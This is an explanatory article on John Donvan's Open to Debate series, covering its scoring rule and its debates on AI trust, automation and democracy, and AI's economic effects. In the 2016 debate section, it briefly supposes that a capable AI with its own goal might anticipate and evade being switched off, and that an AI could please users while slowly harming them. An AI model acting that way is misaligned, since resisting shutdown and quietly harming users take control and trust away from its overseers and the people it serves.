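# John Donvan's debates on artificial intelligence at Open to Debate

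## John Donvan and how his debates are scored

John Donvan (born 1955) is an American journalist and the chief moderator of Open to Debate, a nonprofit series in which experts argue opposite sides of a public question. He spent most of his reporting career at ABC News, where he became chief White House correspondent in the late 1990s, and he also worked for years in Russia, Britain and the Middle East. He and the television producer Caren Zucker wrote *In a Different Key* (2016), a history of autism that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist, and he has made a documentary on the same subject. Open to Debate's biography of him, *John Donvan*, dates his start as moderator to 2008. The series was two years old by then, and others, including the New York radio host Brian Lehrer, had moderated its early events.

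Robert Rosenkranz, an investor and philanthropist, founded the series in New York in 2006 as the American branch of Intelligence Squared, a London debate company. He thought public argument in the United States had become polarized, and that people might soften their views if they heard the other side make its case in good faith. The series was called Intelligence Squared US until April 2023, when it announced its new name, Open to Debate (Open to Debate, 2023). Clea Conner, its chief executive at the time, gave extreme polarization and the loss of trust in American institutions as the reasons for the change. NPR stations air the program weekly, and it is also released as a podcast.

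AI is now a regular subject at Open to Debate. In WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, an interview with Lehrer on May 15, 2026, Donvan recalled that the program held one debate ten years earlier on whether to trust AI, held no more on AI for many years, and then held several within the past year. Those covered the AI bubble, autonomous weapons, chips for China, jobs, and whether dating an AI could be better than dating a human. Two terms that come up often in these debates are existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, as ChatGPT does. A search found no view on AI that Donvan has stated as his own.

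### The format and the moderator's part in it

In an Oxford-style debate, one side argues for a fixed sentence, called the motion, and the other argues against it. In the classic version, which the series used for most of its history, every seat in the hall has a keypad. Before the arguments begin, audience members press 1 if they are for the motion, 2 if they are against it and 3 if they are undecided. Each debater then gives a seven-minute opening statement, with the sides alternating. The debaters spend about half an hour answering one another, the moderator and the audience. Each then gives a two-minute closing statement, and the audience votes again. Donvan announces the totals from both votes only after the second vote.

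Before the 2016 debate on AI began, Donvan told the audience the rules, according to Open to Debate's transcript. Questions had to take under 30 seconds. People could applaud, but he discouraged booing. He asked them "not to debate with the debaters" and to phrase their remarks as questions that would naturally end with a question mark.

He gave a fuller account of the job to Slate's Aisha Harris (2015), in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?* He prepares for about 25 hours in the week before a debate, studying the subject and watching videos of the debaters to learn from the rhythm of their speech when he can break in. On stage he interrupts constantly and tries to let nobody speak for more than a minute and a half. He reasoned that if one speaker gets five minutes, the other side must get five too, and after a rebuttal from each, 20 minutes have gone on a point that may not be interesting.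 He also cuts off personal attacks. When two debaters began shouting at each other across his lectern during a debate on whether the United Nations should recognize Palestine, he walked to the front of the stage, raised his arms and told them to stop.

Preparation decides much of a debate, though. The staff may take six to eight months to find a question with two real sides, word the motion and book people who already hold the positions they will defend. Donvan regretted the wording of "When it comes to politics, the Internet is closing our minds," because the debaters spent their time on what the opening clause meant.

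Eleven years later, on WNYC, Donvan talked less about technique and more about the purpose of the debates. He said many of them come down to trade-offs, which listeners need time to consider before taking a side. He also said that debaters who face an opponent "have to bring reality. Otherwise, they lose the debate." Whether that is true depends on what the vote measures.

### The scoring rule

The winner is the side with the larger swing, where

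$$\text{swing} = \text{share in the second vote} - \text{share in the first vote}.$$

Under the rule Donvan announces from the stage, the side with the larger swing in percentage points wins. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* refers to the greater "percentage change," which would be a different rule. If one side rises from 50 percent to 60 and the other from 10 percent to 18, the first wins under Donvan's rule because it gained 10 points to the other's 8. The second would win on percentage change, having grown by 80 percent compared with 20 percent for the first.

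Subtracting the first vote is meant to keep a side from winning merely because the audience arrived agreeing with it. But it can favor the side that starts with less support. Suppose 60 percent of a hall start out for the motion, 20 percent against and 20 percent undecided. If the two sides are equally persuasive, so that each converts a quarter of the other's supporters and they split the undecided evenly, the side for the motion stays at 60 percent while the side against rises to 40 percent and wins by 20 points.

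| | First vote | Second vote | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Against | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Undecided | 20% | 0% | −20 |

The Against side wins by 20 points because a quarter of a large group is more people than a quarter of a small one. It wins even though it ends the night with fewer supporters than its opponents and didn't persuade people at a higher rate. A side's starting share also limits how much it can gain. A side that starts at 20 percent can gain up to 80 points, while one that starts at 60 percent can gain only 40.

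A side can lose a debate even though it converts a larger share of its opponents' supporters than they convert of its own. *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 of the series' debates, used records of how individual audience members changed their votes, which the series began keeping in 2012. In a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous, the For side started at 57 percent and the Against side at 25. The For side won over 44 percent of the Against side's supporters, lost only 26 percent of its own to them, and did better among the undecided. But its total fell by one point while the Against side's rose by 10, so the For side lost. The analysis found six such reversals in the 88 debates, and also found that when the For side began with 60 percent or more, it lost six times out of seven.

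Seven debates is a very small sample, and sides arguing against a motion showed no such handicap when they began far ahead. Most sides start between 20 and 50 percent, where the analysis found no obvious bias. The rule seems a fair enough way to pick a winner, but it is a poor measure of persuasion because it records only net movement. In Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, Donvan described a debate on whether Western democracy is threatening suicide in which 8 percent of the audience switched from for to against and another 8 percent switched the other way. About one person in six changed sides, but their votes cancelled out. The undecided, who fell from 28 percent to 6, settled the result.

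The same distinction matters for the series' main statistic on changed minds. According to the 2023 announcement, an average of 32 percent of the audience changes its mind "from one side to the other"; Donvan said "up to a third" on WNYC. If only 16 percent switched sides in a debate he singled out for changing minds, the larger figure probably includes people who arrived undecided and then chose a side, which is a smaller change than switching.

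People can also game the vote. Harris told Donvan that she and her friends would vote undecided at the start, whatever they thought, so that their second vote would count toward the swing. He was dismayed but assumed that too few people did this to matter. In a hall of 500, each of them adds a fifth of a point, so 25 of them would add five points. Gene Epstein of the Soho Forum, another New York series with votes before and after, treats any margin below five points as a dead heat. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, he counted 14 such results in the forum's first 60 debates.

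Donvan doesn't claim much for any single result. He tells losing debaters that the same debate in another city might have gone the other way, "because it's so audience dependent."

### What research has found about who wins

The transcripts and votes are public, and several groups of researchers have used them to study what wins a debate. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 debates held between September 2006 and September 2015. The For side won 52, the Against side won 53, and three were ties, so neither side had an inherent advantage. Many results were close, with the two sides' swings differing by less than ten points in 30 percent of the debates.

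They tracked how ideas moved between the teams by following words. If a debater introduced a word and opponents then used it at least twice, the word counted as a discussion point. Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did, mostly to attack them. In a debate on the prospects of millennials, for instance, one side cited their "digital" upbringing, and the other replied that an older generation had founded the companies that made them digital. Three annotators read a sample of 50 points and judged that opponents had challenged the idea in 26 cases and supported it in 7. In most of the rest, the opponents were not really discussing the same idea.

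From measures of this kind the researchers could predict the winner 63 to 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Applause and laughter gave 60 percent. The amount each side talked gave nothing better than chance. This is a real effect but a modest one, from a small sample, and it is a correlation: a team with a better case may simply find its opponents' points easier to attack. (Donvan told Harris that when he guesses the winner he is wrong more than half the time.)

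Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate content from style. They used 118 debates, of which the For side had won 60. Their model assumed that some topics favor one side however well a speaker handles them. For example, the execution of innocent people favors opponents of the death penalty. The model identified the winner 73.7 percent of the time using both content and style, compared with 66.1 percent using style alone. Winning sides used strong topics somewhat more often than losing sides (59.5 percent versus 54.5 percent).

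That is the best support in this research for Donvan's view that debaters must bring reality, but it falls well short of proof. The model learned which topics were "strong" from which sides won, so "strong" here means persuasive to these audiences. People who rated the topics without knowing the results saw a similar gap, which adds some support, but they too were judging how strong the arguments seemed to them.

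Debaters' looks may also matter. In *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, Paxton and Dale (2014) had students rate photographs of 229 debaters from 48 debates. Attractive debaters on the For side were associated with For victories, but attractive debaters on the Against side did not help their own team. More negative language from either side was associated with Against victories. These findings are hard to interpret and less firm than they look, because the statistics rest on more than 6,000 speaking turns but only 48 debate results. None of the three studies checked whether the debaters' claims were true.

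The political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) studied 119 debates in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* and found that audiences changed their minds most on science and technology. The median shift toward the winner was 15.3 points on those subjects and 7.6 on politics, according to his figures, which Open to Debate still publishes. He counted only people who had taken a side, so his shifts are not quite the same as the official swings. Positions that started out unpopular tended to gain, especially on science and technology. Drutman's explanation is that people arrive knowing less about these subjects and with fewer party loyalties to guide them. A big swing in a debate on AI is therefore fairly ordinary, and it may owe as much to how loosely the audience held its first opinion as to the arguments.

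### Episodes without two votes

When the pandemic kept audiences away, the series began making episodes without them and tried doing without a vote. Donvan told Lehrer that they came to miss the data and the friction between debaters competing for a vote. Podcast Reports' *Open To Debate Podcast* (2025) describes the live vote's return for a debate on whether it was too late for Europe to compete in AI. The share answering "not too late" rose from 25 percent to 58 percent. Many studio episodes still have no vote, and therefore no result to report.

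In 2026 the series added a listener poll. In its episode notes, Open to Debate invited podcast listeners to vote online after a debate on capitalism released on August 28. After some weeks without a poll, it invited them to vote again from October 23. The notes for the autumn's AI episodes follow the same pattern. Listeners hear the debate, follow a link and vote within about a week, and the series publishes the result in its newsletter. A debate recorded before a live audience can also have a listener poll, separate from any vote in the hall. Donvan does not moderate all these episodes. Jeff Berman, a podcast host, moderated the November debate on trusting AI agents with personal information.

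A listener poll cannot measure a swing because it has no starting figure to subtract from the final vote. If 60 percent of voters answer yes, the yes side could have gained 20 points and probably won, if 40 percent of the same people would have said yes beforehand, or lost 15 points, if 75 percent would have. A starting figure from a national survey or the live audience would not help much, since those are different people. The voters are also self-selected, because they listened to the end, or at least clicked the link, and cared enough to answer.

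## The 2016 debate on trusting AI, and the question of existential risk

The series held its first debate on AI on March 9, 2016, at the 92nd Street Y in New York. The motion was "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence." That same week AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, was beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Engadget's *Watch leading thinkers debate the risks and rewards of AI* (2016) asked readers whether they should brace themselves for "a robotic apocalypse." The debaters mostly argued about work, ownership and whether a machine can have a mind. Machines that kill humankind came up only near the end, when Donvan asked about them.

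Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, argued for the motion with Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur who had written *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. They debated James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Martine Rothblatt, who founded the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and had commissioned a robot modeled on her wife. Hughes described himself as a transhumanist, someone who thinks technology can make people smarter, happier and longer-lived.

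### Hidden work, jobs and ownership

Lanier began by conceding that it would be crazy to deny that algorithms and sensors hold promise, according to Open to Debate's transcript. He loved automatic translation, and he and his friends had sold a machine-vision company to Google. But he objected to the story people tell about the work. He argued that engineers have no measurable definition of "intelligent" or "conscious," so they learn nothing about a machine by calling it either. He cared about how well a machine worked, and he had seen one with fancy software for choosing a person's drink that people found hard to use.

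Lanier also thought the story hides the people whose work the machine depends on. Skype could translate speech only because its developers collected examples from millions of human translators without their knowledge, and they had to keep collecting to keep up with current events. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* took up his parallel with Go, in which Lee was in effect playing against 30 million moves from earlier human games. Lanier argued that if people think the machine does all this alone, they will treat the translators as obsolete even though the machine still depends on them. He wanted companies to pay the translators.

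Hughes accepted the facts and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if AI is a crystallization of what people collectively know, refusing to trust it means refusing to trust human intelligence. The argument is neat but leaves open who should get the money, and Hughes added that he didn't think AI should be in private hands anyway. A better reply came the following year, when Google DeepMind built a stronger Go program, AlphaGo Zero, that learned entirely by playing against itself. At least for games, the need for human examples turned out to be temporary. Lanier had allowed for this, saying that machines would rehash human work until some unforeseen scientific breakthrough.

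Keen was more worried about who would own AI. He said Google had gathered everyone's intelligence, turned it into the world's most valuable algorithm and paid nobody back. He expected the same companies to own AI, which would take over work in medicine, teaching and the other expert professions. He described them as focused on profit and monopoly, but did not call them bad companies.

Rothblatt answered that someone in the 15th century could have warned that printing would leave scribes with nothing to do, and someone later could have said the same of tractors and farmers, yet far more people have jobs now than ever before. She also said Google would fade as IBM had. Keen replied that printing had also brought the Reformation and the Hundred Years' War, though that war ended in 1453, before Gutenberg had printed his Bible. His better point was that past recoveries do not guarantee the next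 one. He said the vast majority of economists were deeply worried and challenged Rothblatt to name some who weren't. She named none and said economists had been wrong repeatedly. Keen named no worried economists either, so the audience had little evidence for judging his claim. In a 2018 debate on automation and democracy, however, Keen's side argued that fears of economic displacement were overwrought, according to Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?*

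Keen noticed that his opponents disagreed with each other. Hughes had spent a decade arguing that technological unemployment was inevitable, and he welcomed it, since a basic income could free people from "wage slavery." Rothblatt expected an endless supply of new jobs. Donvan asked Hughes whether Keen had found a contradiction. Hughes said people would still have occupations, as aristocrats always had. Donvan pointed out that the aristocrats had serfs, and Hughes said AI would fill that role.

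Lanier thought an agency that handed out everyone's income would attract corruption. Rothblatt later also supported a basic income, as insurance against unemployment that she did not expect. In his closing statement, Keen said no government would have the money or the political will to support people who don't work.

Hughes argued more broadly that politics decides what technology does. AI could make abundance possible, he said, but it would not tax the rich, and it could improve collective decisions without settling whether a country was a democracy. "That is on us," he said after each example. He added that pessimism in democracies would not stop China or North Korea from using AI, but neither opponent wanted to stop building it, so this did not answer their arguments. The rest of his case comes close to supporting the motion, because if the good outcomes all depend on politics, there is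 not much in AI itself to trust. When a woman in the audience asked how he could be so optimistic about politics "after the last two weeks" of the presidential primaries, Hughes told her that democracy was maturing and that it wasn't pretty.

### Conscious machines

Rothblatt argued that AI will replicate the human mind. She said engineers could reproduce what a mind does without copying the brain's connections one by one, just as they had replicated flight without replicating a bird. She imagined a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia, an AI that could recognize their relatives and speak for them when they no longer could. She said fully conscious machines might take roughly 30 years to arrive, about as long as GPS had taken to spread.

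The comparison with flight is weaker than it looks, because anyone can see whether an airplane flies, but, as Lanier said, there is no "consciousness meter." A program that talked exactly like a patient's mother might have no experience, and the family would have no way to test whether it did. Lanier concluded that people should be free to believe what they like about machines, and that technology companies, which he described as de facto governments, should not impose an answer. He called this a separation of church and state. Hughes thought the law could not stay neutral, because courts have to know who counts as a person and might one day have to decide whether a technician who fails to repair a computer has committed malpractice. The two never settled this, and it was probably the sharpest disagreement of the evening.

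Rothblatt also argued that AI would turn out friendly because people would choose friendly systems, just as they avoid stoves that explode. Over time, she said, hundreds of millions of users would stamp out the unfriendly ones, though she allowed that some bad ones would exist. But buyers can select only for what they can see. An AI that pleases its users while slowly harming them is harder to spot than an exploding stove, and it might sell very well. Lanier gave a similar example of schools that teach to the test, lowering their own standards to look good to an algorithm. Keen disputed the other half of Rothblatt's argument, that millions of independent hackers would build AI from open-source software. He said the most valuable companies of the day owned their platforms.

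In her closing statement, Rothblatt asked the audience to think of AI as an art project. She took comfort that people were already debating its ethics when it might be decades or even centuries away. Much of her case rested on her earlier claim that there was "time to get it right."

### Donvan's question about extinction

An audience member had already asked what would happen once a computer was smarter than a person and could replicate itself. Rothblatt called the contrast between human and artificial intelligence a false dichotomy. Lanier compared such a machine to a market, which also does things human planners can't and which people should treat as a tool. Neither said how anyone would keep control of the machine.

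Donvan later returned to the subject, telling Keen that his side had not argued that smart machines might turn on humankind and kill it. But he said serious people outside Hollywood were saying they might, and he quoted Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon." He asked whether the idea was too far-fetched to be relevant.

On existential risk, Keen mentioned the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book he thought had influenced Musk. Keen considered it absurd to expect robots to acquire their own consciousness within five or ten years. He said it was "not impossible," but so speculative that it distracted from jobs and ownership. But the scenario he dismissed differs from Bostrom's, which involves a very capable system with the wrong goals and doesn't require the system to be conscious.

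Hughes agreed with Keen and called a catastrophic AI a "currently remote possibility." He believed governments could prepare for it much as they prepare for cyberattacks, with resilient information systems and the means to turn off parts of the internet. He thought people who imagine an AI that escapes and takes over in ten seconds tend to neglect these precautions.

Lanier was less reassuring. He said that a technology that could destroy the planet could exist and would not need much code, since one could already print self-replicating drones and put guns on them. But he thought it was irrelevant whether such a machine was alive or intelligent. He argued that a machine that hurts people is badly engineered whether it is smart or malfunctioning, and that the useful distinction is between harmful machines and ones that work well. Hughes replied that the two kinds of harmful machine would be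 equally catastrophic.

That is true for the victims, but the machine's intelligence matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the catastrophe, because a capable system with a goal of its own might anticipate that someone is about to switch it off, which a broken drone will not do. Hughes's plan to turn off parts of the internet also depends on whether the system would anticipate it. Donvan closed the round there, joking that when debaters start agreeing "we're in trouble," so nobody pressed the point.

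The time Rothblatt counted on looks much shorter in 2026. Doha Debates' *Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion?* (2026) introduced a town hall in February by warning that AI may surpass human intelligence faster than institutions can adapt. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that public talk of extinction had faded, even though Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety researcher, was still warning of it.

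### What the vote can and cannot show

Lanier and Keen won easily. Donvan read out each side's share in both votes but not the final undecided share, which Vice reported as 11 percent.

| | First vote | Second vote | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ("don't trust") | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against ("trust") | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |

The two sides' swings were 40 points apart. The scoring rule helps a side that starts behind, but it accounts for far less than 40 points here. If each side had converted a quarter of the other's supporters and the two had evenly split 18 points of undecided voters, the For side would have won by about five points.

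The obvious reading is that 11 percent of the audience gave up on AI's promise and another 18 percent made up their minds against it. But very different movements produce exactly the same totals. Here are three of them, in percent of the audience and assuming that the same people voted both times:

| Movement | Nobody switches sides | Simplest reading | Heavy switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided to For | 29 | 18 | 14 |
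| Undecided to Against | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Against to For | 0 | 11 | 25 |
| Against to Undecided | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| For to Against | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Switched from one side to the other** | **0** | **11** | **35** |

The first case is possible because the 30 percent who began on the For side and the 29 percent who began undecided add up to exactly 59 percent. The totals therefore don't require that Lanier and Keen converted any opponents, although the two did convert at least one, since Vice's reporter voted against the motion at the start and changed her vote by the end. Records of individual votes could show which case is closest to what happened, but the totals show only that at least 29 percent of the audience changed its vote.

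Vice also reported an online poll with the opposite result, 57 votes (40 percent) for the motion and 87 (60 percent) against. It called these results "slightly different," although the majority was reversed. Vice gives only one count, so the online swing can't be calculated. The online result resembles the hall's vote before the debate, when 58 percent of those who had taken a side were against the motion. Perhaps many online voters had not heard much of the argument when they voted, or people who follow a livestream about AI like technology more. It is hard to tell from a poll of 144 volunteers.

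### The attendee's objections

An attendee who wrote about the evening for IEET, the institute that Hughes ran, thought Hughes and Rothblatt had argued better and was surprised that they lost by so much. The attendee wrote that swings in these debates are usually smaller. This one was larger than usual, but not extreme for its subject. Among people who had taken a side, the only ones Drutman counted in his study of the series, support for the motion rose from 42 to 66 percent, a shift of 24 points. His median for debates on science and technology was 15.3 points.

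The attendee also remembered that the wording had confused people, because supporting AI meant voting against a motion that began with "Don't." Some who distrusted AI may have pressed the wrong key at first and the right one later, which would have added to the For side's swing even though they hadn't changed their minds.

Donvan anticipated the problem and told the audience before the first vote to "be careful because it's got a negative in it." But his explanation was confusing, because he told those who disagreed to press 2 for "don't Don't or Trust." Before the second vote he warned them again and explained the keys much more clearly by matching them to the teams on stage. So it is quite plausible that some people corrected a mistake between the votes.

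It would have taken a lot of them to change the winner. Suppose that *k* percent of the audience made this mistake and then corrected it. Without the mistake the For side would have started *k* points higher and gained 29 − *k*, while the Against side would have started *k* points lower and changed by −11 + *k*. The For side still wins if

$$29 - k > -11 + k, \quad\text{that is, if } k < 20.$$

Twenty percent of the audience is about half of those who first voted against the motion, and the calculation assumes that nobody made the opposite mistake. So confusion could have inflated the margin, but it probably didn't decide the debate.

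The same arithmetic applies to tactical voting, the attendee's other suspicion. If supporters of the motion deliberately voted against it at first, they too would have had to make up 20 percent of the audience to change the winner. Voting undecided, as Harris and her friends did, could not have changed the winner. Even if everyone who first voted undecided had secretly supported the motion, the For side's true swing would have been zero, and the Against side would still have lost 11 points.

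More seriously, the attendee's claim that 59 percent of the audience ended up distrusting AI doesn't match what the winning side had asked people to vote for. Keen told them in his closing statement that they were "not debating AI" or its potential, only its promise, by which he meant his opponents' ideology. Lanier had praised the actual research all evening. Someone who thought that AI was useful but that Rothblatt's hopes for it were unrealistic could still vote for the motion.

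Open to Debate has since given the debate two other titles. In a look back at its AI debates, it used "Artificial Intelligence: The Risks Could Outweigh the Rewards," which is a different claim and hard to oppose because of the word "could." The podcast reissue, *Should We Trust The Promise Of Artificial Intelligence?*, keeps the original subject but drops the negative. This is a better question, but it reverses the sides, so the 59 percent who voted for the original motion would now answer no. The reissue's description also mentions critics' warnings about the pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), although Lanier and Keen had not made that argument.

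### Later motions on extinction, superintelligence or a pause

A search of the series' archive from 2017 to December 2026 found no debate with a motion on human extinction from AI, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. The search could have missed a debate with an unusual title, because it relied on keywords for the earlier years and went through the listings episode by episode only from mid-August to about November 20, 2026.

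The series came closest to debating existential risk in "Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good?", which Open to Debate (2022) released on September 2, almost three months before ChatGPT came out. Donvan moderated the debate between the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West. In September 2025 the series and the Council on Foreign Relations held a debate that Shore Fire Media announced as "How Should A.I. Be Used in Warfare?" That question can involve mass death, but it is about the choices of armies and governments.

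A well-known public debate on existential risk took place on June 22, 2023, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." It belonged to a separate series, as Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) shows. Rudyard Griffiths, the chair of Munk Debates, moderated it rather than Donvan, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an account of the event. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that the threat was real, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it was not.

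## Debates on automation, work and who gains from AI

Andrew Keen warned in 2016 that AI would take over expert work and that no government would support the people it displaced. He returned to the series on May 14, 2018, at Hunter College in New York, and argued against the motion "Automation Will Crash Democracy," saying that democracies would cope. Donvan explained that the motion combined the subjects of two earlier debates, whether automation calls for a universal basic income and whether Western democracy is threatening suicide.

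Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued for the motion with Yascha Mounk, a lecturer on government at Harvard. Keen's partner was Alina Polyakova, a Brookings Institution fellow who had written a book on Europe's far right.

### From lost jobs to authoritarian politics

In Open to Debate's transcript (2018), Mounk and Bremmer describe how workers could turn against democracy. Machines take jobs, incomes stagnate, and people who see no improvement in their lives stop believing that the political system works for them. They then give more power to a leader who promises to fix everything alone. Mounk thought this had already begun. Bremmer pointed out that one in six Americans already preferred military rule, even though unemployment was only 3.9 percent. He expected much worse once a recession came and companies could replace the workers they laid off with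 machines.

Mounk thought the rich could turn against democracy too. He borrowed a simple model from political science, in which democracy takes hold when

$$\text{cost to elites of tolerating democracy} < \text{cost to elites of suppressing it}.$$

Automation makes democracy more expensive for the people who own the machines and easier for them to suppress. As jobs disappear, voters demand more redistribution, which the owners have to pay for. Meanwhile, robots can replace the soldiers, guards and employees whose cooperation elites used to need. This second half of the argument is more troubling because a basic income doesn't help, since the rich stand to gain more by ending a larger payment.

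But the argument depends on machines being able to do most people's jobs. Mounk said he was relying on what technologists in San Francisco had told him and didn't know if they were right. After the debate he added that if AI fell short of that, the disruption would be much more manageable, like earlier waves of automation, which was a big concession because the motion he defended used the word "will".

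Donvan asked Mounk and Bremmer to imagine the people in one neighborhood who had lost their jobs, some of them college graduates, and to say what those people would do politically that would break democracy. Mounk said they would vote for a larger share of the wealth or, in the worst case, for an authoritarian. Bremmer answered that nobody needed to overthrow anything, because a country can keep holding elections while it walls off people whose labor it no longer needs. He gave Israel and the Palestinians as his example. He worried that a government paying a basic income would likewise feel it had done its duty and start treating the recipients "less like people." This worry is serious, but it stretches the meaning of "crash" and so makes the motion easier to defend.

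Keen and Polyakova disputed nearly every step of Bremmer's argument. Polyakova denied that automation would cause mass unemployment, arguing that earlier technological revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed and that some American employers already couldn't find workers. Keen pointed out that Bremmer had written in his own book that it was too early to know whether technology would destroy more jobs than it created. Bremmer stood by that sentence, but replied that the people losing their jobs had no training for the new ones, however many there were. This was a good reply, because his argument depends on there being a large group of losers, even if total employment doesn't fall.

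Keen also denied that automation explained the rise of authoritarians. He said he hadn't seen much automation in Poland, Hungary or Turkey, and he blamed a longing for community, territory and blood. Mounk called it naive to ignore decades of stagnant incomes. Keen's examples show that democracy can fail without much automation, but they don't rule out automation as a cause elsewhere.

The debaters disagreed most about whether politics could respond to automation. Polyakova recalled that the United States had met the upheavals of a century earlier with mass public education and state universities. Keen cited European antitrust cases and experiments with guaranteed incomes. Bremmer noted that Swiss voters had rejected one such plan, and he put the chance of effective American regulation of the big technology companies at "effectively zero." Keen objected that the state of American politics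 had nothing to do with automation. Donvan overruled him, saying "your response that it's not relevant is not relevant," because Keen's side was relying on democracy's resilience and its opponents could therefore attack it.

Donvan also asked whether voters might use their power to slow innovation, and so weaken the economy their democracy depends on. Keen complained that this turned the debate upside down. Polyakova doubted that voters could do it.

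In 2016 Keen rejected Martine Rothblatt's argument that new work always turns up, but in 2018 he made it himself, comparing Bremmer to the "whiners" of the Industrial Revolution. His views had changed more on politics than on jobs. He still said that people would lose their jobs, although he also said that jobs would survive as a patchwork of part-time ones. But he now thought governments could look after the people who lost their jobs, and he called politics "the solution." He may have been persuaded by his research for *How to Fix the Future*, his newly published book about how people were responding to technology.

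### The 2018 votes

Bremmer and Mounk, who argued for the motion, won because they gained more support during the debate. Support for the motion in the hall rose from 25 percent to 45, while opposition fell from 49 percent to 47, so slightly more people still opposed it than supported it. MediaPost's *Will Automation Disrupt Democracy?* (2018) reported that support among online voters rose from 46 percent to 62.

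Open to Debate also published a breakdown of how individual votes moved. Its totals differ by a few points from the ones Donvan announced, perhaps because it counts only people who voted both times. In percent of voters:

| First vote | Ended for | Ended against | Ended undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (28%) | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Against (47%) | 14 | 30 | 3 |
| Undecided (25%) | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Twenty-two percent of these voters switched sides. Bremmer and Mounk converted 30 percent of the voters who began against them (14 of 47 percentage points), and Keen and Polyakova converted 29 percent (8 of 28). The undecided voters split almost evenly. The two teams were therefore about equally persuasive, and Bremmer and Mounk won mainly because they had more opponents to convert.

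### Acemoglu and West on the direction of AI

The 2018 debaters mostly assumed that automation was coming and would need a political response. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more interested in who decides what to automate. He debated Darrell West of the Brookings Institution on the question "Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good?" in a studio episode released on September 2, 2022, with no audience or vote.

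Acemoglu answered yes, but only for AI "on its current path." In Open to Debate's transcript, he says that companies and governments were using AI mainly for online advertising, surveillance and automation, all of which gave more power to the already powerful. He said that with enough data about how people react, even simple algorithms could keep them online by making them angry, which sold advertising and damaged democratic discussion.

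Acemoglu based his argument about work on a distinction between technology that does workers' tasks and technology that gives them new ones. If a company only automates, it needs fewer people for the same output, and those people lose bargaining power. If it also creates tasks that need people, demand for labor can rise. He said that factory and clerical jobs had driven wage growth from the 1940s to the 1960s because companies kept expanding what those workers did. Since about 1980, he said, companies had used digital tools largely to remove tasks. In his research, he attributed much of the growth in American inequality to the falling incomes of groups that had specialized in the tasks machines took over.

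West's best example ended up supporting Acemoglu's argument. West said that mobile phones had let farmers and fishers in poor countries sell beyond their local markets. Acemoglu knew a study of this among fishermen in Kerala, India, and called the example brilliant. The phones had given fishermen better information and new things to do with it, without automating fishing, and he thought companies were neglecting this kind of technology.

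West blamed policy for most of the harm. He said seat belts and airbags had made cars safer, and governments could make AI safer in the same way. He conceded that AI was "currently an engine for inequality" but thought taxes and weak social programs mattered more, since incomes had become more equal between 1945 and the 1970s under different policies. He wanted workers to retrain at 30, 40, 50 and 60. California's privacy law encouraged him because technology companies could hardly build one product for California and another for Nevada.

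Taxes can't be the whole explanation, though. They directly change what people keep, while Acemoglu's evidence was about what employers paid them. West's call for retraining comes closer to addressing that problem, but retraining helps only if companies create jobs to retrain for.

Acemoglu and West agreed about so much that Donvan had to look for the dispute. He found it by asking Acemoglu why he couldn't be more optimistic, given that people could see the problems and fix them. Acemoglu replied that societies don't adjust to technology automatically. He said medieval lords monopolized improved mills and forced peasants to pay to use them, and textile workers in the British Industrial Revolution endured lower wages and longer days, with conditions taking more than a hundred years to improve. He added that counting on the adjustment makes it less likely to happen. West said he didn't think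 it was automatic either, but he thought the public backlash against technology companies was already leading to new laws.

West and Acemoglu were disagreeing about American politics. West thought AI would do more good than harm if governments chose the right policies, and Acemoglu didn't expect them to. West's position has the same weakness as James Hughes's in 2016, since the question was what AI *will* do, and West mostly described what it could do under better laws.

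### The AI system's answer

The producers had also put the question to an AI system that Donvan called "Anthropic," the name of the company that made it. He read its answer aloud. It listed benefits such as diagnosing disease and automating dangerous jobs, and risks to privacy and employment, along with bias, misuse and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. It concluded that AI would "likely have a net positive impact" if people dealt with the risks.

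Acemoglu asked whether West had written the answer, and West said it was exactly his view. Neither was very impressed. Acemoglu thought such systems parroted their training data without understanding it, and West described the answer as a more sophisticated form of content analysis. If they were right, the answer summarized what people had already written about AI and was not evidence for either side. The company whose product generated it also had an interest in the outcome.

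Still, the answer mentioned existential risk, which both men dismissed when Donvan later raised Elon Musk's warnings. West said that people might need to worry about superintelligent robots in 500 years, since it was hard to build an algorithm good at even ten different things, a view that has aged badly. Acemoglu saw no feasible path to superintelligence and thought that talk of it distracted people from more relevant problems. He has since revised part of this view. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, published in October 2026, the economist Gans (2026) reprinted posts in which Acemoglu accepted that AI models have impressive capabilities, but suggested that the labs may be creating "distorted intelligence" and still asked whose objectives the models serve.

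### Will AI make work obsolete?

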